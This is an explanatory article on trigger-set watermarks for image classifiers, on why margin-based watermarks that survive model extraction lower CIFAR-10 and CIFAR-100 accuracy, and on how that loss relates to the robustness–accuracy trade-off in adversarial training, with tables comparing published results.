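# The accuracy cost of watermarking neural networks and its relation to the robustness–accuracy trade-off

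## What are neural network watermarks and adversarial training?

A neural network watermark is a secret feature that a model's owner builds into the model to recognise stolen copies. In one common kind, the owner trains an image classifier to mislabel, say, a hundred secret pictures, then checks whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes. Such a watermark can have almost no effect on accuracy, but strengthening it to survive copying often makes the model less accurate at its ordinary job.

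Adversarial training, unlike watermarking, aims to make a classifier resist inputs altered slightly to fool it. It also usually reduces accuracy. Some watermarking methods use techniques from adversarial training. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) found that increasing one training setting made their watermark harder to remove and their model less accurate. They likened this to the trade-off known from adversarial training. Some definitions are needed before judging whether the two drops in accuracy have the same cause.

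### Classifiers and test accuracy

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, scores each class on a fixed list, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Much of the research on watermarks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as "cat", "truck" and "ship". Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions and assigns a class to each. The decision boundary is the surface where the answer switches from one class to another.

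The scores depend on the network's weights, which are often millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the right label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, while confident correct answers add almost nothing. The training program takes a small batch of labelled examples, calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, changes the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

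A large network can memorize its training examples, including those with wrong labels (label noise). Accuracy on the training set is therefore a poor guide to quality, so researchers hold back a test set that the network never sees in training. Test accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a drop of one percentage point means 100 more mistakes.

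### How a trigger set identifies a stolen model

Training a good model takes data, computing power and skilled people, but copying one can take few resources. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) explains that a watermark gives the owner a way to identify a stolen copy and claim it. The watermark does not prevent the theft itself.

The approach most relevant here dates from two 2018 papers. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) assigned random classes to 100 abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task. These images and their labels form the trigger set. The researchers added two trigger images to every training batch, and the network had enough spare capacity to learn both the triggers and the ordinary images. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, Molloy, Zhang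 and colleagues (2018) tried three kinds of trigger: ordinary images with a pattern stamped on them, ordinary images with a fixed layer of noise, and images from an unrelated domain. They gave all the triggers in a set the same wrong label. Later papers usually cite their scheme under Zhang's name. In *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead mislabelled 100 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which deliberately adds label noise to the training data.

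Before releasing the model, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the trigger set, which hides its contents but prevents the owner from changing them later. Without this commitment, a dishonest owner could send random pictures to a competitor's model, record the answers, and present them as a watermark. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger inputs, counts how many answers match the chosen labels, and reveals the trigger set so that others can check it against the commitment. The share of answers that match is the watermark accuracy.

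How many matches are enough? Take 100 triggers and ten classes, with every label drawn at random. An unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, so it should score about ten. This holds even for a model with odd habits. If it calls every abstract picture a frog, about ten of the owner's labels will happen to be "frog". The probability that an unrelated model reaches at least $m$ matches follows from the binomial distribution:

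$$p = \sum_{j=m}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\, 0.9^{\,100-j}$$

For 15 matches this gives about 0.07, for 20 about 0.002 and for 21 about 0.0008. An owner who wants the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand therefore needs 21 matches. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) used this test with 50 triggers in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*. In 36,000 trials per dataset with unrelated trigger sets, false alarms occurred about as often as the formula predicts.

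Experiments have produced similar thresholds. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured 30 unwatermarked CIFAR-10 models and, accepting a 5% risk of error, arrived at a threshold of about 15 matches in 100 for the scheme of Adi and colleagues. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports that a cut-off of 20% separated watermarked from clean models well. A copy can therefore lose most of the watermark and still be detected.

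However, the figure of ten chance matches depends on the kind of trigger. An unwatermarked CIFAR-10 model matched 7 of the 100 abstract images that Adi and colleagues used. An unwatermarked model matched none of the mislabelled photographs that Kim and colleagues used, which makes sense because a good classifier gives an ordinary photograph its true label, and the owner has assigned a different one. The 21-match rule is therefore stricter than necessary for such triggers.

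*Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a large trigger set can noticeably hurt the model's performance, while one that is too small cannot provide statistical evidence. The harm to performance can be measured as the accuracy cost, which is the test accuracy of an unwatermarked model minus that of a watermarked model trained in the same way. Lukas and colleagues call this embedding loss. If the unwatermarked model scores 93% and the watermarked one 90%, the accuracy cost is three percentage points.

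### Other things called watermarks

Some schemes write the mark into the weights themselves. Lukas and colleagues describe an early one by Uchida and colleagues, in which the owner averages the filters of one layer and multiplies the result by a secret matrix. Training adjusts the weights until the signs of the resulting numbers encode the owner's message in bits. The owner needs the suspect model's weights to read the message, and a thief who offers the model only as an online service is unlikely to provide them. *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarks that resist copying, sets weight-based schemes aside for this reason. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) defends them. It grants that trigger sets suit online services better, but describes trigger sets as more vulnerable to a thief who perturbs the model's outputs or reconstructs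 the triggers.

A trigger set marks the model and leaves its everyday output unmarked. Watermarking generated text or images is a different subject. It puts a mark in each item a system produces, which helps people tell where that item came from.

### Model extraction

A thief can copy a model without obtaining its weights. In model extraction, the thief collects ordinary unlabelled inputs, sends them to the owner's model (the source model), and trains a new network (the surrogate model) to imitate its answers. If the service returns a probability for every class, the thief trains the surrogate to reproduce all of them, typically by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the service returns only the top class, the thief uses that as the label.

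This is hard to block, because a thief's queries can look just like a customer's. The stolen copy can also lack the owner's watermark. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy model that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 1. As a watermark, the owner also trains it to answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1, an input that no honest user would send. A thief who queries the model only with numbers between 0 and 1 gets a surrogate that answers almost perfectly in that range. But the surrogate answers "no" when the second number is −1, because the thief's data included no such inputs.

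The same thing happens with real images. Kim and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 source model with an ordinary trigger set; it had 93.10% test accuracy and matched all 100 triggers. The surrogate they extracted from it kept 90.60% test accuracy but matched none. In 2021, Lukas and colleagues tried a wide range of removal attacks on eleven watermarking schemes. Every scheme was vulnerable to at least one attack, and extraction was the most effective kind against most schemes. In 2026 experiments by Poursiami and colleagues, extraction still removed the plain trigger set, both from conventional networks and from classifiers that store each class as one long vector.

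Jia and colleagues conclude that an ordinary watermark does little harm to accuracy and is easy to lose for the same reason, which is that ordinary inputs never elicit the watermarked behaviour. To survive extraction, a watermark has to affect the model's answers to ordinary inputs, where it can interfere with the original task. Kim and colleagues' remedy is a margin-based watermark, which trains the model to give the chosen label in a small region around each trigger as well as at the trigger itself.

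### Margin, PGD and adversarial training

The margin of an input is its distance from the nearest point at which the model's answer changes. Ordinary classifiers can be very accurate and still have tiny margins. For most photographs, someone who knows the model's weights can change its answer, for example from "cat" to "truck", with an alteration too faint for a person to notice.

Measuring the margin exactly would mean checking every direction in thousands of dimensions, so researchers search for a bad change instead. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image $x$ with correct label $y$, calculates for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and shifts each value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. If the image has strayed outside the permitted bound, the search pulls it back to the edge. Then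 it repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $S$ the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ the projection back into the permitted range. PGD increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence "descent" in the name. A typical bound lets each colour value change by at most 8/255 of its full range. If PGD finds a change that alters the answer, the size of that change is an upper bound on the margin, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed.

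Adversarial training uses this search as part of the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For a training image $x$, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change $\delta$ can cause in the current model. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over the data $D$, and the outer minimum selects the weights that make the average as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between maximization and minimization. PGD alters each image in a batch to increase the loss, and the training program then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly.

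Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has changed them within the bound. The figure is higher when the attack is weak, and researchers now mostly report results against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's (2026) survey in *VanillaBench* reaches 75.28% against AutoAttack at the 8/255 bound and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images.

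Adversarial training usually lowers test accuracy, a pattern known as the robustness–accuracy trade-off. Bunzel compared 96 CIFAR-10 models trained against changes of this size with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the adversarially trained models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

### Three meanings of "robustness"

Most of the confusion between watermarking and adversarial training comes from the word "robustness". In work on adversarial training, a classifier is robust if its answers stay the same when somebody changes the inputs slightly. This kind of robustness has nothing to do with ownership, and a model without a watermark can be very robust.

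In watermarking papers, "robustness" usually means that the watermark remains after a thief modifies or copies the model, for example by training it further, deleting some of its weights, or extracting a surrogate. Researchers measure this by the watermark accuracy of the resulting model. Watermark strength instead refers to how forcefully the owner embeds the watermark, through the size of the margin, the number of triggers, the weight of the trigger set in the loss, or the level of noise in training. A stronger watermark is not necessarily more robust.

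Proven robustness to changed weights covers only small changes. Bansal and colleagues add random noise to the weights while the network learns its triggers, then prove that the watermark survives any change to the weights within a certain distance. For one of their CIFAR-10 watermarks, the guaranteed watermark accuracy is 93% at a distance of 0.8 and 51% at 1.0, when the owner takes the median over many noisy copies of the model. Both distances are short compared with the 2.85 that the weights moved in the first pass through the data during further training at a low learning rate.

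The guarantee does not cover extraction, because the surrogate starts from random weights that were never near the source model's. When Kim and colleagues tested Bansal and colleagues' method against extraction, the source model matched about 96% of its triggers and the surrogates matched between 3% and 8%.

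## Why does a margin-based watermark lower test accuracy?

Kim and colleagues worked out why an ordinary trigger set disappears when a thief copies the model, then designed their margin-based watermark to prevent this. It ties each trigger more closely to the rest of what the model has learned, which seems to cause most of the drop in test accuracy.

### Why ordinary triggers disappear

Suppose the owner uses a photograph of a cat labelled "truck" as a trigger, while the training set holds thousands of other cats labelled "cat". Kim and colleagues plotted the effect of such an exception in a toy problem with two classes and two numbers per input. After ordinary training, the model gives the trigger the owner's label, but the trigger lies right beside the decision boundary. It is also an outlier in the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the network, where inputs that the network treats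 alike end up close together.

Many boundaries fit the model's predictions on ordinary photographs, including some that leave the trigger on the cat side. This explains why the surrogate learned none of the triggers from Kim and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which had 93.10% test accuracy.

### Training with a margin

Kim and colleagues' solution is to make the exception bigger. The owner chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimise the sum of two losses:

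$$L(\theta; D_b) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{|D_q|} \sum_{(x, y') \in D_q} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\left(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y'\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary average loss on $D_b$, the correctly labelled training images. The second is an average over the trigger set $D_q$, where $y'$ is the label the owner chose for trigger $x$, $h_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The inner maximum, over changes $\delta$ within the bound $\epsilon$, is the same as in adversarial training, but here it applies only to 100 images, all with wrong labels.

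In each training step, the program computes the average loss on a batch of ordinary images. It then runs PGD on 25 triggers, starting from the unchanged images. In each of five rounds, PGD moves every colour value by 1/255 in whichever direction makes the owner's label less likely, so the total change can just reach the bound $\epsilon$ of 5/255. The program computes the loss of the altered triggers with the owner's labels, multiplies it by $\lambda$, adds it to the ordinary loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. If PGD finds an altered version of the cat photograph that the model still classifies as "cat", this step trains the model to classify it as "truck".

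Every source and surrogate model in the main experiment was a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network. Kim and colleagues trained the source models for 200 passes through the data. They set aside part of CIFAR-10's training images as a validation set, drew the 100 triggers from it at random, and gave each a random wrong label. They did the same with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs, in per cent.

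| Model | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 watermark accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 87.81 ± 0.76 | 100.00 | 62.13 ± 4.36 | 100.00 |
| Surrogate trained on the source's probabilities | 91.17 ± 0.76 | 82.00 ± 1.00 | 67.66 ± 0.36 | 70.67 ± 7.57 |
| Surrogate trained on the source's top class only | 91.88 ± 0.40 | 51.33 ± 4.93 | 70.65 ± 0.49 | 40.00 ± 8.89 |
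| Surrogate trained on probabilities and true labels | 93.05 ± 0.20 | 72.67 ± 6.66 | 70.24 ± 0.46 | 62.66 ± 10.12 |

The watermark works, since even the weakest result, 40 matches in 100, is far more than an unrelated model would produce. The surrogates also inherited part of the margin. Kim and colleagues used PGD to find how far they had to alter a trigger before the model's answer changed. The average was about 5.9/255 in the CIFAR-10 source model and 2.4/255 in the surrogate trained on its probabilities.

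The source model, however, scored 5.3 points less on CIFAR-10 than the one with an ordinary trigger set.

### How much 100 triggers weigh

A hundred trigger images can do this much harm because the objective gives each one far more weight than an ordinary training image. It averages the two losses separately before adding them, so with $n$ ordinary images, each has weight $1/n$ in the total, while each trigger has weight $\lambda/100$. One trigger therefore counts as much as $\lambda n/100$ ordinary images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with $\lambda = 1$ one trigger counts as much as about 500 of them. The exact figure is slightly lower because the validation set came out of the 50,000. If Kim and colleagues held back 5,000 images, for example, it would be 450. The batch sizes don't change this ratio, because with smaller trigger batches each trigger appears less often but counts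 for more when it does.

The weight cannot fully explain the lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues write the objective for the ordinary trigger set as the same sum of two averages, so an ordinary trigger also weighs as much as 500 images, yet that model still reached 93.10%. The two methods differ in the loss that the weight multiplies. Once a network has memorised an ordinary trigger, the cross-entropy on it is close to zero, so it adds little to the objective even when multiplied by 500. In margin training, PGD keeps searching for a nearby point where the loss is high. As long as it finds one, the trigger continues to influence the network's parameters as much as hundreds of images would.

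The watermark lowers test accuracy from 93.10% to 87.81%. That difference of 5.29 percentage points is a net increase of 529 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, or about five for every trigger, although the test set contains no triggers. Because this is a net figure, the watermark may have caused more than 529 new mistakes and corrected a few others.

The 5.3-point difference is not quite the accuracy cost as defined earlier, because the model that scored 93.10% carries a trigger set of its own. Kim and colleagues also report no spread for that score, so it may come from a single run. A better reference may be the source model in their test of dataset inference, a method that identifies stolen models by traces of the training data and needs no triggers. That model scored 92.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The model with the margin-based watermark scored 4.2 points lower, a difference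 of about 420 test images. The same comparison on CIFAR-100 gives a difference of 8.8 points (70.97% against 62.13%), but the watermarked runs varied so much that this figure is rough.

Another laboratory has reproduced the loss. In *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, Li, Maharana and Guo (2024) reran the method with a smaller network and half of the CIFAR-10 training images. Their margin-based model scored 83.80%, compared with 90.40% for a model with ordinary triggers.

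### How the harm reaches other photographs

The owner relabels only a tiny region around each trigger. A test image lies inside that region only if none of its 3,072 colour values differs from the trigger's by more than 5/255, or about 2% of the full range. Photographs of different classes normally differ by much more than that, so nearly all of the 529 mistakes must be on images outside the relabelled regions. Those images and the triggers are connected only by the network's weights, which process both.

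The last layer shows how this works. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers that the final hidden layer computes for image $x$. These numbers are called features, and they record things like shapes, textures and colours, though rarely in a form that a person could name. The network scores each class by multiplying the features by that class's weights and adding up. Now take one training step of size $\eta$ on a cat photograph $t$ that the owner has labelled "truck". Counting only the change in the last layer's weights, the step shifts the truck score relative to the cat score, for any other image $x$, by

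$$\eta \left(1 - p_{\text{truck}} + p_{\text{cat}}\right) \phi(t) \cdot \phi(x)$$

where the two $p$'s are the probabilities that the network currently gives the trigger. In a ResNet these features are never negative, so the product $\phi(t) \cdot \phi(x)$ is never negative either. Every image moves a little towards "truck" or stays where it is. Images whose features strongly overlap with the trigger's, which will usually include other cats, move furthest. Their own correct labels pull them back during training, but a cat that was already close to the boundary may end up on the wrong side. The earlier layers spread the change too, because they compute the features of every image with the same weights.

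Ordinary triggers probably avoid this damage because a network can recognise a single photograph by details that no other photograph has. Suppose the network relies on a faint pattern in the trigger that raises some of the 3,072 colour values by an amount $a$ and lowers the rest by $a$. A detector that adds up the values with matching signs gets a signal of $3{,}072a$. PGD can move each value by 5/255 against the pattern, which removes up to $3{,}072 \times 5/255$, or about 60, so it can cancel any such pattern with $a$ below 5/255. The network then has to rely on features that a faint change cannot erase, such as the animal's outline or main colours, which other cats share. This explanation is an inference from the method, but it fits Kim and colleagues' toy problem, where margin training moved the trigger out of its isolated position and towards the bulk of the class that the owner had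 assigned.

Kim and colleagues also made the sharing worse on purpose by replacing the single photographs with 100 blends. Each blend was the average of two or five photographs and had a random label that matched none of them. A blend of a car and an aeroplane, for example, might be labelled "ship". The source model learned every trigger in both cases, but its test accuracy was 79.28% with two photographs per blend and 44.80% with five. The second figure is 48 points below the ordinary model's, or about 48 extra mistakes per trigger, compared with five for single photographs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a blend carrying the features of several classes at once, so that a wrong label on it contradicts more of the correct training data.

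That seems right, but the blends' labels may also have conflicted. Averages of five photographs tend to look alike, and the owner randomly gave them different labels, so the network had to separate very similar triggers with a margin around each. The experiment does not distinguish the two effects. Either way, the size of the relabelled regions does not easily explain why the harm grew so much while the number of triggers stayed at 100.

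### Which photographs suffer

If the watermark lowers accuracy through shared features, the drop should depend on which images the owner picks as triggers, and there is some evidence that it does. Li and colleagues developed a watermark that uses an extra loss term, rather than PGD, to pull each trigger's features towards the average features of its assigned class. They compared three ways to choose 100 CIFAR-10 triggers, always assigning the wrong class to which an unwatermarked model gave the highest probability. The source model's accuracy was 87.90% with ambiguous photographs, such as a horse that could pass for a dog, 87.73% with random photographs, and 82.68% with the photographs that the unwatermarked model classified most confidently. Mislabelling the clearest examples of a class therefore lowered accuracy by about five points more than mislabelling ambiguous ones.

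Random triggers lowered test accuracy only very slightly more than ambiguous ones, and Li and colleagues give no spread for these figures. However, the order was the same on CIFAR-100.

Removing the pull on the features is a more direct test. This raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model with ambiguous triggers by nearly four points, to 91.70%. Li and colleagues say the pull lowers accuracy because the features of different classes overlap, so moving a trigger's features disturbs other images. Removing the pull also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, by almost five points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, removing it lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.25% to 74.94%. Li and colleagues used a different kind of network there, and moving the features of 100 images evidently did not lower its accuracy.

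*Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows an extreme form of this effect. They took unaltered photographs from one CIFAR-100 class, labelled them as another class, and trained the network on them after every ordinary batch. In the worst cases, the network gave the entire class the wrong label. Overall accuracy fell by only about one point, because each class makes up a hundredth of the CIFAR-100 test set. Overall accuracy can therefore hide a total failure on one class. Kim and colleagues' triggers came from random classes and had random labels, which should spread the mistakes more evenly. On average, each CIFAR-10 class would supply ten triggers and have 53 extra mistakes among its 1,000 test images.

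By contrast, *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) uses triggers with an obvious mark and reports almost unchanged accuracy after stamping a small square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and giving them all one label. That is 500 triggers, five times as many as Kim and colleagues used. A network can learn to recognize the square, which ordinary photographs lack, without changing how it classifies other images.

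### The conflict inside the network

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured the conflict directly for mislabelled images without a margin. They gave a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels. While a small ResNet was learning these images, they compared the gradient from them with the gradient from the correctly labelled ones. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a step that lowers the loss on one group of images raises it on the other.

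The two gradients were strongly opposed in every layer. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below −0.75 for most of the time that the network was memorising the wrong labels. The mislabelled tenth of the images also produced as much total gradient as the other nine tenths, so each mislabelled image contributed roughly ten times as much as a correctly labelled one.

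The opposite gradient directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the gradients of any two groups of examples nearly cancel when training settles into a balance between them. The size of the gradients is stronger evidence, because it means that a mislabelled image has a large effect on weights that correct images also use. A hundred triggers are 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training images, but the margin objective multiplies their weight in the loss by hundreds, so the imbalance could be of a similar size or larger.

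Maini and colleagues also found a reason why ordinary triggers lower test accuracy so little. Networks often memorise a mislabelled image with only a few neurons. In one experiment, they set aside certain neurons for memorised examples during training and then switched those neurons off. Accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images dropped from 99% to 3%, with little effect on the correctly labelled training images. A network can evidently store an ordinary exception fairly separately from what it has learned about other images.

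### Could missing data augmentation explain the loss?

*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the loss mainly to the margin-based watermark's incompatibility with data augmentation. Augmentation randomly shifts, crops or mirrors the training images, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice, and it usually improves test accuracy a good deal. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the watermark reduced accuracy by more than 10%. When Xiao and colleagues trained a watermarked model further, this time with augmentation, its accuracy rose from 73.77% to 82.50%.

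Missing augmentation may well explain part of the loss, and perhaps why the loss is so much larger in some laboratories than in others, but it cannot easily explain all of it. A network trained without augmentation normally fits its training images almost perfectly and does worse only on new ones. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that a margin-based model classified only 88.46% of its own CIFAR-10 training images correctly, while a normally trained network of the same design came close to 100%. The margin-based model's test accuracy was not much lower, at 85.73%. Most of the loss therefore already appeared on the training images, as one would expect if learning the triggers interfered with learning those images. Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as they widened the margin, which missing augmentation alone would not explain.

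### Copies that are more accurate than the original

Oddly, every surrogate in Kim and colleagues' table is more accurate than the model it was copied from. A surrogate trained on the source model's probabilities reaches 91.17% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.81% for the source model. Adding the true labels raises this to 93.05%, practically the same as the model with ordinary triggers, and that surrogate still gives the owner's label on 73 of the 100 triggers. Accuracy also rose from source to surrogate in the reruns, from 83.80% to 86.51% in Li and colleagues' experiment and from 85.73% to 89.00% in Zhu and colleagues'.

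Further training has a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues trained the source model for another 100 passes, its test accuracy rose to 90.64%, recovering more than half of the 5.3 points it had lost, while its watermark accuracy fell to 82.33%.

These copies have the same architecture as the source model. A ResNet-34 can evidently reach high accuracy while still giving most of the wrong answers on the triggers, so a shortage of capacity does not explain the source model's five-point loss. The more likely cause is the requirement of a wide margin around every trigger, which the copies do not meet. In the surrogate that reached 93.05%, the average margin around a trigger was about a third of the source model's. This is also some reason to doubt Kim and colleagues' view that the trade-off is inevitable, at least at its full size.

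The surrogate can be more accurate than the source model because the thief trains it on the source model's answers to ordinary photographs and never on the triggers, so it doesn't have to preserve the trigger labels in the regions around them. It can learn the general pattern in the answers without copying many of the source model's scattered mistakes. It still copies some of them, and these mistakes, which lower accuracy, also help the watermark survive. When Zhu and colleagues removed from the thief's queries all the images that the source model had misclassified, the share of triggers that survived copying fell from 78.6% to 53.4%. The mistakes therefore explain only part of the watermark's survival.

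Surrogates do not always recover the lost accuracy. With the blended triggers, surrogates trained only on the source model's answers to CIFAR-10 images had about the same low test accuracy as the source, at 80.06% for blends of two photographs and 44.40% for blends of five. Surrogates that also had the true labels reached 90.30% and 89.76%, respectively, but kept only 42% and 10% of the triggers. When the source model misclassifies about half of the images, its answers contain too little correct information for a surrogate to recover the accuracy. The surrogate's accuracy also depends on the queries. A thief who queried the main CIFAR-10 model with photographs of house numbers got a surrogate with 72% of the triggers and only 63.99% test accuracy.

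Kim and colleagues also tried a more thorough kind of copying, in which the thief alters each query with PGD and trains the surrogate on the source model's answers to the altered images. This gives the thief much more information about where the boundary is. The surrogate matched 98.33% of the triggers, but its test accuracy was 84.94%, below the source model's 89.47% in that experiment. The surrogates that copied the boundary less closely had gained accuracy. This surrogate's drop may not come entirely from the watermark, because training on altered images can lower accuracy by itself.

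## How much accuracy do different watermarks cost?

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the margin-based watermark lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by four to five percentage points. Other laboratories have since found about the same loss for this method, while an ordinary trigger set usually lowers accuracy by less than one point. For some other watermarks, the published figures differ by several points even on the same dataset.

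### The costs side by side

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison with the most repetitions, training 20 models for each watermark and dataset in the 2026 version of *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten older watermarks with an unwatermarked model and proposes a new one. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) tests five watermarks on a ResNet and three of them on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate.

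The table combines their results with earlier ones and gives the drop in accuracy from watermarking in percentage points. A negative number means the watermarked model was more accurate than the unwatermarked one. Where a study reported no unwatermarked model, the drop is unknown, and the number in brackets is the watermarked model's test accuracy in per cent.

The plain trigger sets consist of unrelated images, except in Li and colleagues' study, which used mislabelled photographs. Bansal and colleagues' randomized smoothing adds noise to the weights. Jia and colleagues' entangled watermark trains the network to represent triggers and ordinary images in similar ways. MEA-Defender builds each trigger from images of two different classes.

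| Study | Dataset and network | Unwatermarked accuracy | Plain trigger set | Randomized smoothing | Entangled | Margin-based | MEA-Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | – | 17.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 6.4 | – | 15.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | Caltech-101, ResNet-34 | 96.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 14.2 | – | – |
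| Qiu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.16 | 0.7 | – | 0.1 | 5.4 | – |
| Qiu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.87 | 0.2 | – | 1.7 | 5.5 | – |
| Qiu and colleagues | TinyImageNet, EfficientNet-B3 | 53.90 | 0.4 | – | −0.2 | 34.5 | – |
| Ngo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.86 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.8 | – | – |
| Ngo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 77.06 | −1.3 | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 98.32 | – | 1.1 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
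| Kim and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 92.03 | – | 7.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | none reported | – | (93.95) | (93.26) | (85.73) | (85.03) |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | none reported | – | (78.84) | (72.75) | (69.22) | (59.11) |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | none reported | (90.40) | (91.10) | – | (83.80) | – |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | none reported | (86.60) | (88.00) | – | (80.20) | – |
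| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ViT-B | none reported | (94.90) | (17.61) | – | (92.60) | – |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | none reported | (64.30) | (66.80) | – | (60.95) | – |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet, ViT-B | none reported | (75.30) | – | – | (70.06) | – |

The reference in Kim and colleagues' row is their dataset-inference model, which has no trigger set. Ngo and colleagues tried several kinds of trigger. Their two rows are for photographs of house numbers, all labeled "airplane".

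Margin-based watermarks lowered accuracy by fairly similar amounts across studies. On CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues measured a drop of 5.4 points with VGG16, an older design than ResNet. Li and colleagues' margin-based models were less accurate than models with an ordinary trigger set, by 6.6 points with ResNet-18 and 6.4 with VGG11. The full drop from an unwatermarked model was probably slightly larger, because the ordinary trigger set may itself have lowered accuracy by a fraction of a point. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues found a drop of 8.5 points.

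In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a ViT, the margin-based model was five points less accurate than their own watermarked model, which reached 97.60%. The loss looks milder, at 2.3 points, when measured against the model with an ordinary trigger set, but that model is a poor reference. Surrogates copied from it reached 97.34%, close to the accuracy of Li and colleagues' own model, so an unwatermarked ViT could probably do about as well.

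The one extreme result is from Qiu and colleagues' margin-based model, which reached only 19.39% accuracy on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The number of classes can't fully explain this, since Li and colleagues' model was only 5.2 points behind its reference on the much larger ImageNet. Qiu and colleagues report no spread for the figure, which may come from a training run that went wrong.

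Most of the other watermarks that Qiu and colleagues tested lowered accuracy only slightly. Frontier stitching, which uses slightly altered images close to the decision boundary as triggers, lowered it by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the three datasets. Exponential weighting, which exaggerates the differences between large and small weights while the network learns the triggers, lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. A scheme that changes pixels according to the owner's signature lowered it by 0.4 to 0.8 points. An invisible pattern that differs from image to image lowered it somewhat more, by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

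Ngo and colleagues also tested ROWBACK, whose triggers are images altered to fool the network. It trains different layers in turn so that the watermark spreads through all of them. ROWBACK lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.0 to 2.7 points, depending on the triggers and labels.

### Cheap watermarks are easier to lose

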